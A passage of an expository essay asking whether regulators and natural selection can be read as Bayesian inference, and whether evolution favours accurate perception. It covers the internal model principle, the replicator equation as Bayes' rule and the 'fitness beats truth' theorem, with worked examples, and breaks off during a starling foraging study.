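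A bad prior can make conclusions as wrong as a bad model can. In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, one person claimed that a Bayesian program with the right data can't produce garbage, and another answered that it can if it has the wrong prior. For example, the map that assigns the counter Beta(1,000,001 + h, 1 + t) also satisfies the equation, but it is equivalent to starting as if one had already seen a million heads. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it gives an expected chance of heads of about 0.999996.

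*Information mechanics* (2026) points out that Bayesian updating guarantees internal coherence but not faithful inference about the world, since many consistent explanations may fit the same observations. Consistency is therefore not evidence of accuracy, and the cheap counter shows that it isn't necessary for accuracy either.

One response is to add constraints from outside the system. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that coherence is not enough to make something a system of beliefs. Another person must also be able to interpret it, from the believer's words and actions, as beliefs about a shared world. This test may work well for people, but a coin counter doesn't speak and does very little, so an interpreter has almost no evidence to use.

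### The internal model principle

There is a stronger case for describing a regulator as reasoning, because it has to cope with its surroundings. According to the *internal model principle*, a result in control theory, a regulator that succeeds against a class of disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a model of whatever produces them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, showed when such a regulator can also be interpreted as holding beliefs about the source of the disturbances.

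Consider a heater that keeps a greenhouse warm through cold nights. It runs on a 24-hour timer, and a thermometer resets the timer if the greenhouse gets too hot or too cold. The principle, in the form that Baltieri and colleagues examine, makes four assumptions:

1. There is an environment, a controlled system and a controller. The environment (the weather) changes by its own rule, and nothing the others do affects it. The controlled system (the greenhouse) responds to both of the others. The controller (the heater and its timer) receives the full state of the controlled system as its input.
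2. The controller succeeds. Wherever everything starts, the greenhouse and weather eventually reach the target states and stay in them for good.
3. Once everything has settled, the controller runs on its own. The timer's next position depends only on its present one, and no longer on the thermometer.
4. Once everything has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole arrangement. If one knows the state of the weather, one can work out the greenhouse temperature and the timer's position.

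With the first three assumptions, the controller's state can be read as a belief about the whole arrangement, including the controller itself. With the fourth, it can be read as a belief about the environment alone. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Each state of the controller stands for all the environmental states that occur with it.

For example, suppose the environment goes through 168 states, one for each hour of the week, and the weather is the same every day. When the timer is at 3 a.m., its "belief" is the set of seven states in which it is 3 a.m. An hour later, the timer is at 4 a.m., and the set contains the seven 4 a.m. states. Someone who knew the hour but not the day would update in the same way.

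Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth assumptions are strong. If random gusts cool the greenhouse, a heater must keep reacting to the thermometer to hold the temperature within a few degrees of the target, which violates the third assumption. They find it hard to give any reason for the fourth.

The result is also weaker than the word "belief" suggests. Once the arrangement has settled, the timer's beliefs change with time but not in response to observations. The authors call this a simplistic form of Bayesian filtering. The timer may have gained information from the thermometer when the thermometer brought it into step with the days, but that happened before the stage the theorem describes.

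### Doorstops and detectives

A few months later, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general theorem without the third and fourth assumptions. The regulator need not observe everything it regulates, and it can keep responding to its inputs. An observer chooses which joint states of regulator and environment count as good. The regulator is good if there is some set of these states that the pair never leaves once inside.

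The observer can then read each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. If this belief is true now, the regulator's next belief will also be true, because the pair of states stays within the set. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently, as long as the regulator is allowed to forget information it no longer needs. Every good regulator can therefore be read as having a model of its environment.

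The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, that its surroundings are in one of the states in which the door stays open, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who follows up clues and eliminates suspects. The theorem also applies to her, but her beliefs depend on what she finds out. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is. They also stress that the observer chooses what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

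The philosopher Daniel Dennett's older idea of the *intentional stance* may help to separate the two cases. It treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this improves predictions of its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes testing whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with holding certain beliefs about hidden states and acting optimally on them to achieve a goal. But consistency shows only that such a description is possible, not that it is useful. Attributing beliefs to a doorstop adds nothing to predictions based on its weight and the friction of the floor, whereas knowing whom the detective suspects helps to predict whom she will visit next.

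## Does natural selection learn about the world?

Attributing beliefs to a population of plants may be more useful than attributing them to a doorstop, because the population's make-up changes with what happens to it. If we treat each type's share of the population as the probability of a hypothesis, natural selection in a simple model follows Bayes' rule exactly. Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), and Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010, first appeared in 2009), found this match independently.

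### From counting offspring to Bayes' rule

Suppose a population of N plants contains several types that breed true, and type i makes up a share xᵢ. Its fitness, fᵢ, is the average number of surviving offspring per plant, and the parents die after reproducing. The N xᵢ plants of type i therefore leave N xᵢ fᵢ offspring. All the types together leave N f̄, where f̄ is the mean fitness, or the sum of xⱼ fⱼ over all types. Dividing one by the other gives type i's new share:

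xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄.

This is the *replicator equation* for generations that don't overlap. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis Hᵢ and evidence E has the same form:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E).

| Natural selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share before selection, xᵢ | Prior probability, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(E \| Hᵢ): the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true |
| Mean fitness, f̄ | Normaliser, P(E): the overall probability of the evidence |
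| Share after selection, xᵢ′ | Posterior probability, P(Hᵢ \| E) |

Fitness can exceed one, as when a plant leaves eight offspring, but a likelihood can't. This difference doesn't matter because selection, like Bayes' rule, depends only on ratios. Multiplying every type's fitness by the same number also multiplies the mean by that number, so each type ends up with the same share of the population as it would have otherwise.

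### Wet years and dry years

Suppose every plant makes ten seeds, and only those suited to the coming year's weather survive. Type A makes eight seeds suited to a wet year and two suited to a dry one, while Type B makes five of each. Most of A's dry-year seeds die, but without them the lineage would die out in the first dry year.

If the types start with equal shares and the first year is wet, A's plants leave eight offspring each and B's leave five. The mean is 6.5, so A's new share is 0.5 × 8/6.5, or about 61.5%. Suppose an observer thinks the probability of a wet year is either 80% or 50%, and at first considers the two equally likely. After one wet year, her probability for the 80% hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, which is also about 61.5%.

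A wet year multiplies the odds of A to B by 8/5, or 1.6, and a dry year multiplies them by 2/5, or 0.4. If 70% of years are wet, a typical decade multiplies the odds by 1.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 1.72. After ten such decades, the odds are about 224 to 1. But in roughly one century in five, 66 or fewer years will be wet by chance, and the odds will fall.

A wins in the long run because its split is closer to the true frequency than B's, though it still doesn't match it. A type that split its seeds 70 to 30 would beat both. Neither type perceives the weather, so the example doesn't show whether evolved organisms perceive the world accurately.

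Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, make "nearer" exact. They measure the mismatch between the true probabilities, p, and the probabilities implied by a type's seeds, q, with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of year. A type's long-run growth rate is a quantity that is the same for all types, minus D. Here D is about 0.028 for A and 0.082 for B. The difference, 0.054, is the average yearly rise in the natural logarithm of the odds.

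The type whose split is nearer in percentage points doesn't always win. If 65.5% of years were wet, A's split would be 14.5 points off and B's 15.5, but B would win, because A loses more in a dry year than it gains in a wet one. A type that prepared every seed for rain would disappear in the first dry year, just as a hypothesis that gave an event zero probability is permanently ruled out if the event happens.

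Bettencourt and colleagues also use the match to answer an old objection that fitness is circular. If the fittest types are by definition those that reproduce most, then "the fittest reproduce most" explains nothing. Yudkowsky's claim that some processes work because they are rational could be circular in a similar way. The match avoids this problem because type A's 80% describes how the plant prepares its seeds, which one could measure before knowing the weather.

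The population passes the consistency test Virgo and colleagues proposed if one reads shares as probabilities and the seeds' splits as the model. It also tracks the climate, because past weather changes its make-up lastingly, and this change makes the population grow faster if future years resemble past ones.

However, selection can find only the best type available. Shalizi's main results cover Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false. Under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses that diverge least from the truth in the long run. In the evolutionary version, selection drives a population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness and reduces its diversity.

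### The same equation without learning

Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating "also follows the replicator equation", and called it an extra simple case. He didn't claim that everything that follows the equation is Bayesian. Many other processes follow it too, including radioactive decay. In 700 million years, about half the uranium-235 in a lump of ore decays, but only about a tenth of the uranium-238. If we treat the surviving fractions, 0.5 and 0.9, as the isotopes' fitness, the replicator equation correctly gives their new shares. The ore has learned nothing about its surroundings, because these fractions would be the same in almost any surroundings.

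Fitness in living things can also be hard to interpret as a prediction. Suppose type C leaves eight offspring in a wet year and six in a dry one, while type B leaves five in either. C then increases relative to B whatever the weather. This can't happen with two hypotheses about the weather, because if a wet year favours one of them, a dry year must favour the other.

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) proves a corresponding result for games, in which an opponent's actions take the place of the weather. If one strategy dominates another, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better, then with the usual expected payoffs we cannot read all the strategies as predictions about the opponent. When a player has three or more strategies, this may be impossible even if none dominates another.

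An alternative payoff, which uses the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, always allows a Bayesian reading. But under this payoff, selection eliminates strictly dominant strategies, which it favours under the usual payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperation takes over even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. This seems a serious drawback to keeping the Bayesian reading of selection in this way.

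Fitness may also depend on the population's make-up. Suppose a nectarless flower comes in yellow and purple, and bees learn to avoid the more common colour. If 90% of the flowers are yellow, the purple ones get more visits per flower and leave more seed, until the two colours are equally common. In the Bayesian reading, "yellow" would lose support because it was already probable. But a hypothesis doesn't ordinarily become a worse predictor when more people believe it. This is why Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation.

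Harper also proves that when a population is near a mix that small groups of mutants cannot invade, the divergence between this stable mix and the current one keeps falling. In the flower example, where the stable mix is even, the divergence is 0.51 when 90% of the flowers are yellow and 0.09 when 70% are. The population still moves steadily towards the even mix, but that mix is a balance between the colours, and neither colour has turned out to be the better hypothesis.

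### Mutation and a moving target

Selection alone never produces a type that the population lacks, just as Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If no plant splits its seeds 70 to 30, selection can't create one that does. Mutation can, but it isn't in the table above.

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) adds mutation as a second step after selection. Suppose 1% of each type's offspring are of the other type. After the first wet year, selection gives A a share of 61.5%, and mutation then changes this to 0.99 × 61.5% + 0.01 × 38.5%, or about 61.3%. An observer would make the same adjustment if she thought the climate had a 1% chance each year of switching between 80% wet years and 50% wet years.

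Statisticians call this kind of model a *hidden Markov model*, in which a hidden state changes at random and can be observed only through noisy data. The adjustment is the *prediction step*, which uses an estimate of the present state to estimate the next one. If mutation comes before selection, the result corresponds to the *filtering step*, which estimates the present state from all the evidence so far.

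An observer who expects the climate to change should never become certain about it. Similarly, B's share after mutation can't fall below 1%, however long A has outcompeted it. Akyıldız points out that in many such models the influence of the past decays exponentially. He therefore thinks evolution is more like an algorithm for tracking a moving target than like learning, by which he means fitting the parameters of a statistical model.

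Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that mutation breaks the analogy with Bayesian learning, and cites Akyıldız as having shown that the equation with mutation can't be written as a Bayesian update. But Akyıldız concluded that it is a form of Bayesian updating, for a hidden state that changes. They agree about the mathematics, in which selection followed by mutation is Bayes' rule followed by an ordinary prediction, rather than a single application of Bayes' rule.

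A better objection is that this prediction has nothing to do with why plants mutate. A mutation rate of 1% may come from errors in copying DNA, whether the climate changes every decade or never. If the climate is stable, a population that mutates is updating consistently with a false model, like the coin counter attached to an alternating device.

### Mutations as natural experiments

Iacovacci proposes that evolution is a process of causal inference. In a drug trial, no patient can both take the drug and not take it, so researchers compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. When a haploid organism (one with a single set of chromosomes) copies itself with one mutation, the parent and offspring are unusually well matched, because they live in the same environment and share all their other genes. The parent serves as the control and the mutant as the treated patient.

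The effect of the mutation is the mutant's fitness minus its parent's, over the same period. The average over many such pairs is the mutation's average causal effect, on four assumptions:

- One organism's mutation doesn't affect another's fitness, and each mutation comes in only one version.
- A mutant's observed fitness is its fitness with that mutation.
- Mutations arise independently of whether they would help.
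- The mutation has some chance of occurring and some chance of not occurring.

Iacovacci then divides the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E[f τ]/f̄.

The first term is the effect of selection, which depends on how much fitness varies. In the second term, τ is the change in fitness due to mutation, averaged over all of a type's offspring, including those that don't mutate. E[f τ] is the population average of f times τ.

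Suppose half the plants leave three offspring and half leave one, so mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. Selection alone raises the mean by 1/2. If 1% of the fitter plants' offspring mutate into the weaker type, τ is 0.01 × (1 − 3), or −0.02, for the fitter type and zero for the other. The second term is then (0.5 × 3 × −0.02)/2, or −0.015, so mean fitness rises by 0.485, which matches a direct count of the offspring.

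When harmful mutations occur above a critical rate, called the *error threshold*, selection can no longer keep the fittest type. Iacovacci says this has no parallel in the Bayesian account, but Akyıldız's version may provide one, because an observer can't locate a target that moves faster than evidence about it arrives.

It is less clear that the population infers anything from these experiments. Under selection, a mutant's success depends on how it compares with the population average, not with its parent. In the example, a mutation that let the weaker plants leave 1.5 offspring instead of one would be an improvement, but the mutants' share of the population would still shrink because the average is 2. The two comparisons agree when the whole population starts as one type, the case Iacovacci uses to show how mutation effects determine the shares of new mutants. A biologist who measured parents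 and offspring could infer a mutation's effect in either case.

Iacovacci developed the account for asexual haploid organisms in a constant environment, so it does not cover alternating wet and dry years. Fitness that depends on the population's make-up violates the first assumption, though the assumption still holds approximately when the dependence is weak. The equation for mean fitness also leaves out chance differences in reproduction.

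### How fast does selection learn?

Such chance differences cause *genetic drift*, random changes in a population's make-up that matter most when the population is small. The *Moran model* includes drift. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and then a random individual dies, so the population stays the same size. Suppose ten plants are evenly split between two types, A and B, and A is 10% fitter. A will still die out about 38% of the time. In an evenly split population of 1,000, it almost never will. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a hypothesis's probability can't drop to zero unless the evidence rules it out.

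In *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2023), Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues compared the Moran model with a Bayesian learner. They simulated a population of 1,000, evenly split at the start between types A and B, without mutation. The task was to find out whether A was twice as fit as B or B was twice as fit as A. A was the fitter type in every trial, so they treated its share of the population as the population's confidence in the right answer. The Bayesian learner started with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility and updated these probabilities after every birth and death.

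Over 12,000 trials, the learner's average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, and the population's after about 10,000. A generation, counted as one birth per member of the population, takes 1,000 steps, so the learner took roughly a tenth of a generation and the population roughly ten generations.

Unlike a natural population, the learner could choose the mix of A and B before each step to make the next birth and death as informative as possible. As its uncertainty fell, it settled on 734 A's out of 1,000. Miller-Dickson and colleagues also tested a Bayesian observer that had to use whatever mix the evolving population produced. Over 150 steps, this observer picked the wrong type about as often as the population did, if the majority type counts as the population's choice.

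Near an even mix, the population follows almost the same rule as the observer. If A is fitter, the number of A's rises by one with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 1/6. If B is fitter, these probabilities are reversed. Each rise therefore doubles the odds that A is fitter, and each fall halves them. The observer favours A when there have been more rises than falls, which is also when A is in the majority.

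The observer and the population differ greatly in confidence. After ten more rises than falls, the observer's odds on A are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, but A's share of the population is only 51%. The population's make-up still contains almost all the evidence, and its learning looks slow partly because shares are being read as probabilities. If each extra A is instead read as a doubling of the odds, the same population learns fast near an even mix, though it still reproduces as if A were hardly better than B.

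The population was slower than the learner but also steadier, since its confidence varied much less from trial to trial at the same average confidence. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slowness may help a population persist by keeping it from committing too soon to the wrong type. They tested only constant environments, but changing ones would test this idea better.

Their comparison also distinguishes gaining fitness from gaining information. As A spreads, mean fitness rises, but births and deaths eventually provide less evidence about which type is fitter. Once every plant is an A, further steps provide none. A population held at 734 A's would keep producing evidence, but 266 of its members would always be the inferior type. The Bayesian learner avoided this drawback because its probabilities were separate from the population it was testing.

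### When efficiency requires accuracy

Under some conditions, gains in fitness go with gains in accuracy. Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, considers organisms that live on *free energy*, the energy available to do work. Each organism extracts work from part of its environment through an idealised cycle. Its method is ideal for one particular set of probabilities for the states of that part, so the organism has an implicit model of its environment even though it estimates nothing.

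If the true probabilities differ from those implicit in an organism's method, each cycle wastes free energy equal to kT × D, where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the true probability of a state is 70%, and one organism's method is ideal for 80% and another's for 50%. The first organism wastes about 0.028 kT per cycle and the second about 0.082 kT. The same divergences determined how fast the two seed-splitting types grew. Lloyd concludes that if reproduction is proportional to the free energy that organisms convert into work, the population performs Bayesian inference.

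The match with Bayes' rule also depends on the constant of proportionality. If growth responded half as strongly to free energy as the match requires, an observation that should multiply the odds by 1.6 would multiply them by only √1.6, or about 1.26. The population would move in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but not far enough.

Lloyd's derivation also assumes that the environment has no memory, although he says it extends to correlated sequences with stable statistics. The assumption about reproduction is harder to accept for whole organisms. At room temperature, the two amounts of wasted energy differ by about 2 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle. A plant's seed production may depend much more on pollinators, grazing and disease than on saving this much energy. The result therefore shows when selection would be Bayesian, but it doesn't establish that selection usually is.

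### Overfitting in evolving populations

Selection could also favour types that fit accidental features of recent years. Statisticians call this *overfitting* when it happens to a model with too many adjustable parameters. A plant that timed its flowering by twenty cues might do badly next year even if it suited last year perfectly.

In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) simulated natural selection in populations of mathematical functions. Each function turns environmental cues into a trait, and its fitness increases as the trait gets closer to the best one for that generation. The best trait is set by a fixed rule applied to the cues, plus random noise. The complexity of a function or rule is its number of adjustable parameters. The main simulations had 2,000 functions at each level of complexity and used the replicator equation to calculate how common each function became.

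In any one generation, the fittest function was usually among the most complex. But functions that did best in one generation often did much worse in the next, and the drop was larger for complex ones. In the long run, the functions that took over typically had the same complexity as the rule, although the simulation didn't directly penalize complexity. Functions that were too simple lost because they couldn't match the rule closely enough.

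Rappeport and Nitzan explain this by grouping all functions of the same complexity into a class. The fitness of a class is the fitness of its best current member multiplied by an *Occam factor*, which is that member's share of the class before selection divided by its share afterwards. If the best member has a fitness of 4 and its share of the class rises from 1% to 2%, the Occam factor is 1/2 and the class has a fitness of 2. In complex classes, the best member is often rare because it did poorly before, which keeps the Occam factor low generation after generation.

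Simple functions do better at first because their average fitness is higher, and selection has not yet found the best members of each class. When Rappeport and Nitzan changed the rule often enough, this early advantage became permanent, and selection favoured functions simpler than the rule. So complexity and rapid change in an environment can have opposite effects on how complex the evolved functions are.

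These simulations leave out mutation, recombination and fitness that depends on the population's make-up, and nearly all of them start with every level of complexity equally common. Selection therefore only had to filter functions that already existed. Smaller populations ended up with the right complexity less often, because a small random sample of complex functions is less likely to include a good one. When small neural networks replaced the linear functions of the main simulations, more complex rules still led to more complex networks, but their complexities no longer matched one to one.

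## Does evolution favour accuracy or only success?

Natural selection acts on an organism's perceptions and beliefs only through what the organism does. A population can therefore track the climate well even if none of its members perceives the climate accurately. Whether selection also makes perceptions accurate depends on how much accuracy an animal needs to act well.

Nozick thought that evolution had fitted human reason to the world, but only closely enough to be useful. Kant had suggested that the objects we know conform to our minds. Nozick reversed this, proposing that reason conforms to reality through evolution. According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, he held that the ability to generalise from particular cases may have spread because it often led to truths. The results can seem self-evident without being exactly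 true, just as Euclidean geometry is technically false but "true enough" for measuring a field.

Nozick suggested that evolution also installed the assumptions behind some of philosophy's oldest problems, including that we can learn from past cases and that others have minds. Our ancestors' relatives who had serious trouble with these assumptions left no descendants. This explains why we find the assumptions hard to give up, but it doesn't prove them, and an assumption that is true enough for one purpose can be too rough for another.

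### When one mistake costs more than another

Nozick also suggested that selection might favour excessive caution, even though it often leads to false beliefs about danger, because the occasional true belief matters more than the false ones. Psychologists call this kind of trade-off *error management*. It explains cautious behaviour well, but cautious behaviour doesn't require false beliefs.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that may be a snake. Ignoring a real snake costs 100 units of fitness, and fleeing when there is no snake costs 1. Fleeing from a real snake in time costs nothing. If the probability of a snake is p, staying costs 100p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p. Fleeing is better when

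1 − p < 100p, or p > 1/101,

which is slightly less than 1%.

If 5% of rustles are snakes, an animal that always stays loses 500 units over 100 rustles, while one that always flees loses 95. The second animal flees needlessly 95 times, but it may still correctly put the chance of a snake at 5% and flee because that is well above the threshold.

Another animal might believe that every rustle is a snake. It would flee just as often, so selection would favour neither animal as long as the losses from each mistake stayed the same. But suppose both are now sitting on eggs, and each needless flight means a loss of 30 units because the eggs get cold. The threshold for fleeing rises to a snake probability of 30/130, or about 23%. The animal with the accurate estimate stays and loses an average of 5 units per rustle, while the other still flees and loses 28.5. The first animal can use the same estimate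 for both decisions because it keeps the probability separate from the losses.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a prey animal that survives better because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, an example discussed on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). The benefit comes from running early and doesn't require the error, since an animal that saw the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet would be equally safe. Misperception can also help in other ways. The same discussion cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart. A town map that enlarges the crowded centre is useful for a similar reason, although its distances are wrong.

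### Judging a mechanism by its original problem

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that we should judge an evolved mechanism by how well its design solves the problem it was selected to solve, using the information available to our ancestors. For example, running in zigzags is a poor way to reach a new place but a good way to escape a predator. On this view, logic and probability theory are the right standard only if following them was part of solving the problem.

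Colour vision shows how this standard works. A green car looks green at noon and in the red light of sunset, because the visual system compensates for normal changes in sunlight. Under sodium street lamps, the same car looks brown. Cosmides and Tooby would not count this against the visual system, since it evolved under sunlight.

Cosmides and Tooby make a similar argument about reasoning. People often get conditional probabilities wrong when they receive the data as percentages. They do much better with counts, such as 50 trees with red fruit, of which 5 are apple trees and 45 are cherry trees. Most people can then see that a tree with red fruit has a 5 in 50 chance of being an apple tree. Cosmides and Tooby think this is because our ancestors encountered frequencies as counts of events and never as percentages.

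This standard is a kind of reliability in which evolutionary history fixes the range of conditions. It gives a reasonable way to choose the range, which is otherwise up to the person making the judgement. But it can't replace accuracy as a standard for individual beliefs. Someone who sees the car under a street lamp and concludes that it is brown has a false belief, even though their visual system is well designed. The standard also depends on knowing which problem a mechanism evolved to solve, which is easier to establish for colour vision than for the ability to follow an argument. People can also use reason for purposes that played no part in its evolution, as Nozick pointed out.

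### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make a much stronger claim, that natural selection tends to eliminate accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens et al., 2017), which Hoffman co-wrote, supports this with a theorem about two strategies that compete for resources.

Both strategies start with the same senses, the same prior probabilities and the same knowledge of what each state of the world is worth. Both use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state is, given a sensation. They differ in what they do next:

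- The "Truth" strategy takes the most probable state for each sensation and ignores the others. It then chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- The "Fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues' example has three foods, here called A, B and C, and two sensations, x₁ and x₂. Food B produces x₁ three-quarters of the time, and A and C each produce x₂ three-quarters of the time.

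| Food | Prior probability | Fitness | Probability given x₁ | Probability given x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The most probable food is B given x₁ and C given x₂. Since B is worth more than C, Truth chooses x₁, for an average payoff of (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5. Fitness-only chooses x₂, for an average payoff of (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6. Truth does worse because it doesn't account for the one-in-five chance that x₂ comes from the very nutritious food A.

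In general, Truth can't have a better first choice than Fitness-only, because Fitness-only chooses the highest average payoff by definition. When their first choices differ, Fitness-only ordinarily does strictly better and eventually takes over the population. The theorem puts the probability of this, over all possible fitness functions and priors, at no less than

(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of possible sensations. This is one-third for 4 sensations and 98% for 101.

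The formula depends on how often the two strategies make the same first choice. Prakash and colleagues estimate this by counting possible pairings of choices as if they were equally likely, on the grounds that fitness and priors can be "pretty much arbitrary". But both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, so their choices aren't independent. For example, if the senses identified each food with certainty, the most probable food would always be the actual one, and the two strategies would always agree.

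A more basic problem is that "Truth" is an odd name for a strategy that considers only the most probable state and ignores the other probabilities. When the gardener's sensor reads "frost" in early September, the chance of frost is about 31%. No frost is more likely, so a gardener who followed the Truth strategy would leave her dahlias uncovered. If losing them would be ten times as bad as covering them needlessly, she should cover them, and she can do so without believing anything false. The theorem shows that acting on all the probabilities is better than acting on the most probable state alone, not that inaccurate probabilities are better than accurate ones.

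Hoffman and his colleagues defend the *interface theory of perception*, which compares the senses to a computer desktop. A folder icon helps someone use a computer without showing how it stores files. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that we should take our perceptions seriously, and so avoid cliffs and snakes, but that we must not take them literally. He counts even space, time and physical objects as adaptations of our species.

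The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* makes the theorem conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Hoffman and his colleagues reject this assumption. They use it to compare the two strategies on equal terms, and then argue that the result undermines it. However, the winning strategy also calculates the probabilities of world states, so the theorem does not show that a strategy could win without calculating them.

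Selection could give a real animal a fixed preference for x₂, which would earn the full 6.6 without any calculation as long as the payoffs stayed the same. But if the animal became unable to digest food A, the average payoff of x₁ would fall to 45/13, or about 3.5, and that of x₂ to 39/15, or 2.6. An animal that still had the probabilities could switch to x₁ at once, while one with a fixed preference couldn't. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing fitness functions, because it holds at each moment. This is true of a strategy that recalculates its averages, but recalculating them requires information about the world as well as about past payoffs.

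### One sense and many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, test whether changing goals favour accuracy. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it would do well to see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both are bad for eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell these pools apart to find food.

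Berke and colleagues simulated animals that had to choose among 11 amounts of a resource but could see only two colours, red and green. Each animal inherited a rule that gave every amount a colour. The researchers called a rule *veridical*, or true to the world, if it kept the amounts in order, so that all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones or the other way round.

In one of their examples, amounts 1 to 11 have payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. A rule that shows the middle five amounts as green and the rest as red works very well, because green amounts are worth 17.6 on average and red ones 4. A veridical rule that shows amounts 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green is much less useful, because red amounts are then worth 9.2 on average and green ones 11.

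Suppose the animal also has a second goal, for which the payoffs fall steadily from 10 for the smallest amount to 0 for the largest. Under the first rule, red and green amounts are both worth 5 on average, so the colours don't help the animal choose between amounts for this goal. Under the veridical rule, red amounts are worth 8 on average and green ones 2.5.

Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 animals for 1,500 generations. In each generation, the animals made 100 rounds of choices, and those with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring. An animal always knew which goal applied, but the colours it saw couldn't change with the goal. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals. With one goal, the most common rule at the end was veridical in only 8% of simulations. This share rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000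 goals, 82% of the surviving animals split the amounts as evenly as possible, into five and six.

The result depends on the colours staying fixed. If the frog saw pools one way when it wanted to lay eggs and another way when it was hungry, each way of seeing could serve a single goal without being accurate. Berke and colleagues reply that human perception doesn't seem to work like this. People who have measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and know they are equally long still see one as longer. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can affect perception, so their argument is conditional on perception staying fixed when goals change.

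The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that usefulness can drive representations towards truth. In his view, Hoffman's argument works only for animals that respond to single cues. Many animals have to combine information that reaches them in different ways. A pool's usefulness may depend on how salty it is and how thirsty the animal is, and the animal's eyes can't register that usefulness without information about its thirst. It is simpler for the animal to detect salt with one sense and thirst with another, then combine the two. This argument doesn't require thousands of goals, since a single goal may be enough if its payoffs vary with the animal's state.

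Both replies assume that the world has some structure worth representing. The payoffs in Berke and colleagues' simulations came from smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts usually had similar values. If payoffs had varied at random from one amount to the next, keeping the amounts in order would have given no advantage. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, counted over all possible fitness functions, most of which are very irregular. Smooth functions seem more realistic, since two pools that differ slightly in saltiness are usually about equally good for eggs.

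The standard of accuracy in these simulations is also modest. A rule that sorts 11 amounts into "less" and "more" preserves only some of their order. That is accurate enough to refute the claim that selection always favours a distorted interface, but it doesn't show that space or physical objects are as we see them.

### Starlings that walk or fly

Kacelnik used two experiments on birds' choices to illustrate the difference between fitness-based and consistency-based rationality.

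In the first study, *To walk or to fly?* (2001), Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik let starlings choose between walking and flying for food. Walking uses little energy but brings in food slowly, while flying is the opposite. The researchers set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 levels. At each level, they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds chose the two equally often.

They compared these points of indifference with the predictions of three measures. If a reward contains G joules and getting it takes t seconds and uses C joules, the measures are:

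- gross rate, G/t
- net rate, (G − C)/t
- efficiency, G/C.

Gross rate, efficiency and net rate can give very different predictions. Suppose a reward contains 600 joules, walking uses 2 joules per second and flying uses 10. A bird can get one reward either by flying for 40 seconds or by walking. If it maximises gross rate, it should accept a walk of up to 40 seconds. If it maximises efficiency, it should accept a walk of up to 200 seconds. If it maximises net rate, it should accept a walk of up to about 86 seconds, which matches the flight's net rate of (600 − 400)/40, or 5 joules per second.

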